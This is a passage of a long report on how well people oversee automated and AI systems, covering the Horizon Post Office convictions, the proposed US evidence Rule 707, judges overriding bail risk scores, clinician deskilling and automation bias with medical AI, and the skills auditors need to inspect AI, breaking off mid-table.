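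New Jersey judge Julien Neals told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used generative AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that he then banned it in his chambers. But he also said the intern's law school had already prohibited AI in internships, so an earlier ban had failed. Requiring someone to look up every case and quotation before a ruling goes out would be a better safeguard, since it works whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

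Finding these errors took no technical knowledge, since a judge who has never used a chatbot can check whether a case exists. The errors got through because nobody checked the drafts carefully, if at all. Judges have long signed opinions that clerks helped to draft, and this worked well enough when a clerk might misread a case but would hardly ever invent one.

Fake citations are unusually easy to expose because both sides can look up published cases. Evidence from a private computer system is much harder to challenge when the records of its faults belong to the other side.

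### What happened with Horizon

The worst example so far involved ordinary accounting software, not AI. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of Britain's post office branches, and from 1999 the Post Office gave them a Fujitsu system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible for it. It prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

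A few years earlier, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 still kept computer records out of criminal trials in England and Wales unless the side relying on them showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that Parliament repeal section 69. Computers were becoming more complex, which made it harder to certify that one had worked properly throughout. The commission also accepted the view that most computer errors are either obvious or come from someone entering the wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

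Parliament repealed section 69 without replacing it, so courts rely on an older common law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Judges had developed this presumption for things like traffic lights and speedometers, which do one simple job and whose failures people tend to notice.

Under the presumption, the prosecution still had to prove that Horizon was reliable if a sub-postmaster produced evidence of a fault. The Law Commission had counted on this safeguard, but the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's error logs and the Post Office's files. Sub-postmasters could see that the figures were wrong but usually could not say why. To get the records, the defence had to explain what it was looking for, which it could not do without the records. As prosecutor, the Post Office had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and it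 repeatedly failed to do so.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had more help than most defendants, including her own computer expert. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon data but received only part of it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

In a civil case with about 550 claimants, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could make accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and that its original version had not been "remotely robust". He had heard experts from both sides, who had access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. Courts could test Horizon once claimants had the money to bring a large case and the right to see the records. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's.

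Sources differ on how many people were convicted. News reports usually give more than 900 prosecutions or convictions, about 700 of which the Post Office brought itself. The public inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, put the number of convictions at about 1,000. In 2024 the UK Parliament passed a law to quash most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the Scottish Parliament passed a separate law for Scotland.

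Even if section 69 had not been repealed, it might not have saved many defendants. In 1993 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's tills, so a Post Office manager might have been able to vouch for Horizon. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no court had to examine the computer evidence in their cases. The failure to disclose known faults seems to have done more damage than the presumption alone. But the presumption made that failure easier to get away with, because the Post Office could win without showing anyone how Horizon worked.

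In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a two-stage remedy. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known bugs, its security audits and how its owners manage errors. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if those documents gave reason to doubt it. A judge could run the first stage with little technical knowledge, because an organisation's failure to produce a list of known bugs is itself evidence of how it manages its software.

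Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. It wanted to avoid repeating the problem with section 69, which could require the prosecution to prove that every breathalyser was reliable, and it suggested exempting routine material such as text messages from any new rule. The presumption was still law when the consultation closed, 25 years after the repeal of section 69.

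### A rule for machine evidence without an expert

In the United States, if an expert witness relies on an AI system, Rule 702 applies and the judge must examine the method. But if a party offers the output on its own, or through a police officer who ran the program and does not know how it works, it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the group of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules, began studying AI in 2023. In May 2025 it recommended publishing a new Rule 707 for comment (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2025). The vote was 8–1, with the Department of Justice against, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Under the draft, "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony.

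The rule drew 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline, according to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

One dispute was whether the problem exists yet. Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative on the committee, said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already demand an expert if they did. In a letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department warned that the rule would probably create problems where few existed. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence, and gave the example of software for examining phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but if someone feeds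 that copy into an AI tool to work out who is connected to whom, the tool is doing work that an expert would do.

Horizon is a reason to side with Owens. By 2010 hundreds of people had been convicted, yet a count of the cases in which a court had found Horizon unreliable would have turned up few or none. The people best placed to find faults were on the side that benefited from hiding them. A shortage of disputes about AI evidence could likewise mean that there is little bad evidence, or that defendants can't tell when the evidence against them is bad.

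The other main dispute was whether the rule would let in more bad evidence than it kept out. The NACDL (2026), an association of American criminal defence lawyers, objected that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to do without experts, and so weaken Rule 702. It added that states tend to copy the federal rules and could be left with one that is hard to change as technology develops. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative law group, similarly argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the text would let in unreliable testimony.

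The committee's preferred redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain to the judge how the AI reliably produced the evidence. Judges could accept other proof, such as independent tests that show a low error rate, only in exceptional circumstances. The redraft also requires notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" so that the rule doesn't cover emails and faxes.

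Under an explanatory note with the redraft, judges should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain them, but the party offering them can overcome this with an expert who explains how the system was trained and with validation studies that show it rarely errs. This is reasonable, since an unexplained system with a well-measured error rate may be safer than one with a persuasive explanation and no tests. But the approach relies heavily on error rates, which few of the judges in Gatowski's survey could explain. The note helps by listing things to look for, such as whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, whether the system was tested in similar conditions, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated it.

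A drawback of the redraft's narrower wording is that it would probably not cover an accounting system like Horizon, because it applies only to machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

### Where Rule 707 stands

On 7 May 2026 the evidence committee decided not to put the redraft of Rule 707 out for comment yet, because it wanted to hear from technologists and practising lawyers in the autumn. In June its parent committee, which must approve any proposal, discussed other evidence rules but received Rule 707 only for information (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2026).

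The evidence committee next met in Boston on 15 October, according to U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*. It had planned a symposium on whether Rule 707 and a draft rule on deepfakes were needed and, if so, how to word them. LCJ, a group that speaks for companies in civil lawsuits, asked in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* that any rules remain workable for litigants. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

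The committee's next meeting is on 14 April 2027. Its chair, Jesse Furman, said in May that even a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect until December 2028, so a rule published a year later would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. That fits the estimate of more than three years in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). The regulatory lag would be at least six years, counted from when the committee began its work.

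The deepfake rule has raised the same doubts about timing. When federal court researchers surveyed judges, only 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a deepfake challenge. At present, a witness who recognises the people in a video can usually get it before a jury, even if the video might be fake. Under the draft, a party who claims something is a deepfake would first have to produce evidence of it. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the item was probably genuine. Shapiro also asked how anyone could produce evidence of a fake that nobody can detect. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, admitted the difficulty but said there would sometimes be clues, such as which device a file came from.

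Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes instead to treat an AI system's statements as hearsay, according to Legal Theory Blog's summary, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). Courts generally do not let a witness repeat what someone else said outside court as proof that it was true, although there are many exceptions. No rule currently squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Under Bellin's proposal, the officer could repeat ChatGPT's answer only if it fell under an exception.

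Applying the hearsay rules to AI statements is attractive because judges use those rules all the time and would not have to master a new technical test. The committee was sceptical because the usual cure for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. That seems a better argument for excluding AI statements than for admitting them unchecked. The exceptions to the hearsay rules are a more serious worry. The existing exception for business records leaves the opponent to show that a record is untrustworthy. If courts applied it generously to AI, defendants could, like the sub-postmasters, need evidence that only the other side had.

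### When judges overrule a risk score

Judges also oversee AI systems in use. In many American courts, a program scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. The judge sees the score and can ignore it.

Judges often override recommendations based on risk scores. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider these scores when setting bail, and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges departed from that default more often than not. The law changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

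It is hard to tell whether overruling the score improves decisions, because the outcome is known only when the judge releases someone. A court can see whether a person released despite an unfavorable score returns, but it can't learn what a person detained despite a favorable score would have done.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found a way round this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Courts assigned bail cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more defendants than others. The behaviour of defendants whom lenient judges released helped the researchers estimate how similar defendants would have behaved if strict judges had released them too. They could then compare the results of each judge's overrides with those the algorithm would have achieved.

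When they overruled the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they were less likely to overreact to striking events. A court that forbade all overrides would therefore lose these judges' better decisions, though on these figures its overall accuracy would improve.

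A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024), had results more favorable to judges. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them worse. The two studies used different courts, scores and measures of error, so neither refutes the other. Together they suggest that a score has to be compared with judges' decisions locally.

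Some overrides are deliberate choices by judges who understand the score but are pursuing a different goal. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, examines sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a score for each defendant's risk of reoffending. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who get high scores because they are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people seem less to blame.

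This defence works better for sentencing than for bail, where the legal question is mostly whether a defendant will flee or do harm. A bail judge whose overrides are no better than chance is failing at that task, and may not know it, because courts don't routinely tell judges how their overrides turned out. A court could send each judge a yearly list of the defendants they released when the score favoured detention, and what those people went on to do. It could not report what detained defendants would have done if released, so the judge would learn about mistaken releases but not mistaken detentions.

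## Do clinicians catch the mistakes of medical AI?

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel get the same one-sided feedback as bail judges. A laboratory tells them whether each growth they removed was precancerous, but they learn about the ones they missed only if a cancer appears years later. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen can help them miss fewer growths. They also have to notice when the software misses one, which takes the same skill the software is meant to support.

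### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where a computer controlled the process. Designers automated whatever they could, which left the human operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurred.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An operator who used to run a plant by hand but now only watches it may have become inexperienced, and will have to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs an unusually good operator. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

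Experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and Ben Green makes much the same objection to human oversight of government algorithms. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the most investment in training operators.

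Her argument does not fit all of medicine. In a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, the doctor still steers the instrument and looks at the bowel wall when the AI is on. The doctor gets some practice every day, but it takes evidence to tell whether that is enough.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

Automation bias can make clinicians miss an AI's mistake even when they have the skill to catch it. Deskilling is the loss of that skill, and it becomes apparent when clinicians work without the AI.

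A trainee who learns with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling". It is the hardest of these problems to detect, because the trainee has no earlier unaided performance to compare with. Researchers would need to compare trainees with a similar group who had trained without AI, and such groups will become rare as hospitals adopt it.

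### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software for colonoscopies in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors got used to it.

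Researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

| Colonoscopies | Number | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The rate fell at all four centres and for most of the 19 doctors, although four improved. All 19 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

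A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were rushing.

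Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The centre that started with the highest rate, 39.7 percent, lost 12 points, while the two that started at around 22 percent lost much less. Unusually high rates tend to be partly luck and to fall on their own, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge.

These doctors also found slightly fewer adenomas with the AI on than they had before it arrived, which is puzzling because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had found that such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Heavier workloads or different patients could explain the drop, because they would lower detection with or without the AI. So could a real loss of skill that the software only partly made up for.

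### Critics and replies

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised the workload problem in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). He also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

The numbers support Osmani's view. Nearly half the colonoscopies counted in the second period were done without AI, so the doctors were still practising without it. If the software caused the drop, a change in attention is a more likely reason than lack of practice. Budzyń and Romańczyk seem to agree, since they told GI & Hepatology News that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior".

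Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed a more favorable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps might put less effort into looking for them and more into exposing every fold of the bowel. That should have raised detection on days with AI above the old level. It didn't, although the extra workload could have hidden a gain. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off. The Polish doctors were already working without it on many days, so if the drop was real, such practice alone did not prevent it.

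Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, of Sheba Medical Center in Israel, worried more about trainees, who might learn to wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. In a reply printed with both letters, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that this needed testing. They described their own study as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for clinical trials to test whether the effect is real.

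### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial has since found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

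| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their higher rate afterwards is not good evidence of a lasting gain, because some of the doctors with low rates did few colonoscopies in that phase. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the group's rate ended about where it had started. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 7 percent lower than at the start, with a range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. A fall as large as the Polish one lies outside that range, though the two studies measured different things. The studies don't come from rival groups, since Yuichi Mori of the University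 of Oslo worked on both.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so the effect may wear off. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it did not improve their results.

A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years while half of its examination rooms had the software. Doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI, but their detection without it did not decline, and the doctors who were best at detection improved. Doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden some deskilling.

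Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors in the Japanese data found significantly more invasive cancers without the software than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, and noted that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across. Because the software mainly helps with small, subtle growths, they thought it more likely that the two groups of patients had differed. Their explanation seems right, but it also shows how much such comparisons depend on which patients are in each group.

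On this evidence, AI may make experienced doctors less attentive when they work without it, but nobody has shown that it does lasting damage to their skills. Never-skilling is largely untested. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they used the software, so their results are weak evidence about people who learn with it from the first day. *Reply to Henry and East* cites one retrospective study, by Orzeszko and colleagues, in which early training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

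### When researchers make the AI wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The next 40 included 12 that were wrong.

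*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment with a language model. Twenty radiology residents read reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel).

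| Experiment and readers | Correct with right advice, or none | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Aneurysm study: inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
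| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The breast rows compare wrong advice with right advice, so any help from the right advice makes the drops larger. The aneurysm rows compare wrong advice with no AI and show how often readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable.

More senior readers were misled less often in all three experiments, but the very experienced radiologists in the mammography study still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. In the language-model experiment, "senior" meant four or five years into training with a completed rotation in breast imaging, so it reflected recent specialised practice more than age. When the AI gave a falsely low risk for a cancer, the junior residents chose the right next step in only 48 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent when the estimate was correct. But this experiment used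 text descriptions and had only ten residents in each group, and real images might give different results.

All three experiments tested advice that was visibly there. An AI can also fail by leaving a cancer unmarked, and experience may be less help against that. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers went through 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. The set included 14 cases in which the AI had missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They had looked at the cancers less often and for less time, the radiologist Filippo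 Pesapane explains in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

An expert can judge a spot that the AI marks by mistake, but nothing prompts the expert to look at a spot the AI fails to mark. This would also explain why the senior residents resisted falsely low risk estimates, since the written reports had already described the lesion and the residents did not have to find it. The eye-tracking study was small, and researchers had filled its test set with errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

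Clinicians may also defer to AI for reasons unrelated to skill. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, told Science Media Centre Spain that agreeing with the machine can seem less risky than having to defend overruling it. Doctors defer to human experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. In another trial, even doctors with 20 hours of AI training reasoned worse when a language model's suggestions contained errors.

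### Experience does not always predict who benefits

In the largest study of radiologists cited here, however, years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much AI assistance would help or harm a radiologist. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks.

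Other researchers have found that beginners gain more from AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, describes a study of 18 readers in which AI assistance raised the sensitivity of those with less than five years' experience to about that of those with ten or more. But many of the review's studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, so Yu and colleagues' result deserves more weight.

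The result from Yu and colleagues need not contradict the wrong-advice experiments, because it measures the overall effect of assistance, while the experiments measure how people cope with errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI is right in 90 percent of cases. A junior reader's accuracy rises by 12 percentage points when the AI is right and falls by 50 when it is wrong, for an average gain of 5.8 points. A senior reader gains 8 points when the AI is right and loses 14 when it is wrong, which also averages 5.8. A hospital then couldn't use experience to predict who benefits more on average, even though experience would be a good predictor of who is likely to catch a mistake. Another possible explanation is that experience matters less for chest X-rays.

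A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that its most senior radiologist is its best check on an AI. It could test this by adding a few known errors to the AI's readings and seeing who catches them.

### Would the AI do better alone?

If an AI is more accurate than the doctor who reviews its answers, the doctor may introduce more errors than they correct. Human review would then lower the quality of care. This is the most serious objection to relying on clinicians as overseers, and one trial seems to support it.

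Goh and colleagues, whose trial Sánchez reviews, gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only the usual reference sources. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models are far stronger, so the AI's lead on such cases has probably grown.

But the trial did not test oversight directly. The doctors could consult a chatbot, but nobody asked them to check a finished answer from it. Some may have asked it poor questions or dismissed good suggestions, though the trial did not establish why they gained so little. The trial also used only six cases, and someone had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts. The nurse in Nevada who refused to give a dialysis patient fluids had seen a catheter, which a written case would include only if someone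 had already noticed it.

The comparison looks different for other tasks:

- Screening for diabetic eye disease. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system caught 87 percent of cases and correctly cleared 91 percent of people without the disease. This met the targets agreed with the American regulator, with no specialist checking the images. AI alone can be good enough for this narrow task, but the trial did not test whether a specialist's review would have made it better or worse.
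- Breast screening. A Swedish trial of 105,934 women compared AI-supported reading with the standard two radiologists. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds did not increase. Radiologists still took part, so the trial supports people working with AI and leaves open how AI would do alone.
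- Colonoscopy. In a trial of 685 patients, AI raised adenoma detection from 40 to 55 percent. Someone still has to steer the instrument and remove the growths, so there is no AI-only version to compare. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials like this exaggerate the benefit, if doctors who regularly use AI do worse on the days without it.

Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains the pattern. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation. If it is right, doctors will add most where they can easily check an AI's answer or have information the AI lacks. For written cases that include all the facts, the objection looks strong, and a hospital that insists on a doctor's review should have to show that the review helps.

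### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Reviewing an AI gets harder as the AI improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose an AI answers yes or no on 1,000 scans, and a radiologist reviews every answer. The radiologist reverses 80 percent of the AI's wrong answers, but also 5 percent of its correct ones.

| AI's error rate | AI's errors | Errors caught | Correct answers reversed | Objections that are right | Errors left after review |
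|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% | 65 |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% | about 52 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% | about 50 |

With the weakest AI, review cuts the errors from 100 to 65. With the AI that errs once in 100 scans, the same radiologist raises them from 10 to about 52. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly reverses, review helps only when

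e × c > (1 − e) × w.

If an AI system is wrong 1 percent of the time, a reviewer who catches 80 percent of its errors must wrongly reverse fewer than about 0.8 percent of its correct answers to reduce the total number of errors. Few people are that accurate in a difficult field.

The table also overstates the radiologist's performance because it assumes that attention never flags. Someone who reviews 50 scans a day would see an error about every two days at an error rate of 1 percent, and about once in 20 working days at 0.1 percent. If Bainbridge is right, the share caught would probably fall well below 80 percent. In Dratsch and colleagues' main test, almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, which gave radiologists far more reason to stay alert than they would have at work. But no patient depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care.

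The mix of cases may also affect people's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when an AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how suspicious a scan has to look before they act on it.

Review leaves fewer errors if an objection leads to a second opinion instead of an immediate reversal. In the example with 10 errors, the radiologist objects to about 58 answers. If a second radiologist with the same accuracy judges those answers independently, and the AI's answer changes only when both object, about 6 errors remain. That makes review worthwhile again, but only barely, and the benefit would be smaller if the two radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

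In British breast screening, two people read each scan and disagreements go to arbitration. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used records from 50,000 women to simulate replacing the second reader with AI, with people still arbitrating disputed cases. Sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin of 5 percent.

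### Errors that a single patient cannot reveal

Even skilled, attentive clinicians can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A nurse who sees one false alert can't tell whether the model is bad or the patient was unusual, and a missed case produces no alert to question.

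Another widely used program picked out patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients who needed help. Its cost predictions were accurate, so a doctor who checked them against actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Researchers discovered the problem by comparing the program's scores with the illnesses of 49,618 patients. In their simulation, removing the bias raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

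## Do auditors and regulators have the skill to inspect AI?

Academics found the bias in that program on their own initiative. Auditors and regulators are supposed to look for such faults routinely, and they need different skills from those of a nurse or radiologist.

### What an AI inspection consists of

An inspector usually starts by reading documents, then runs tests and asks for access to the system and the people who built it. The inspector then reaches a finding and, if the law allows, makes the company act on it.

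| Step | What the inspector does | Skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reads the maker's test results, fault records and risk assessments | Knowing what should be there and isn't |
| Tests | Runs the system on chosen cases and counts errors | Statistics, programming, knowledge of the field |
| Access | Examines the model, its training and its logs, and interviews staff | Fluency in AI, and skill at interviewing |
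| Finding | Decides what the evidence supports | Judgment and independence |
| Action | Orders a change, imposes a fine or stops the system | Law, and the will to use it |

Someone who knows what to ask can learn a lot from documents. Early in 2026 METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon figures, reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists its sources, including five passages left out of the public version, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Someone without fluency in AI would have struggled to think of those questions.

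Testing depends on statistics that are much older than AI. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses. An inspector who runs 3,000 tests has a 74 percent chance of missing the fault, and would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

The inspector also has to test the right thing. Irene Solaiman is policy chief at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she said an evaluator who tests only a model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Repeating someone else's test may require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which companies guard closely.

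Generalists can still do part of this work. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which mostly checks how the Dutch government spends money, examined nine algorithms in use at public bodies. It used a list of questions about responsibility, data, privacy, security and ethics. Only three algorithms met all its basic requirements. The police had not checked for bias in a program that predicts where crime will occur. An auditor can discover that a check is missing without being able to write the program. But these were fairly simple algorithms, and a checklist would be less useful for a model whose own makers can't fully explain it.

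### Who has the skill and who has the power

Few inspecting bodies have both the skill and the power to inspect AI. Government regulators have legal powers, and financial and internal auditors have long-established methods for checking what a company claims about itself. Specialist AI evaluators such as METR have most of the technical skill, but nobody has to obey them.

The table shows the position at four public bodies, from their own statements, job advertisements and budgets. The figures are from 2024 and 2025.

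| Body | Staff, money and pay | Power over AI makers |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff, including lawyers and administrators; many specialists on fixed-term contracts | Can demand information and evaluate general-purpose models; the Commission can impose fines |
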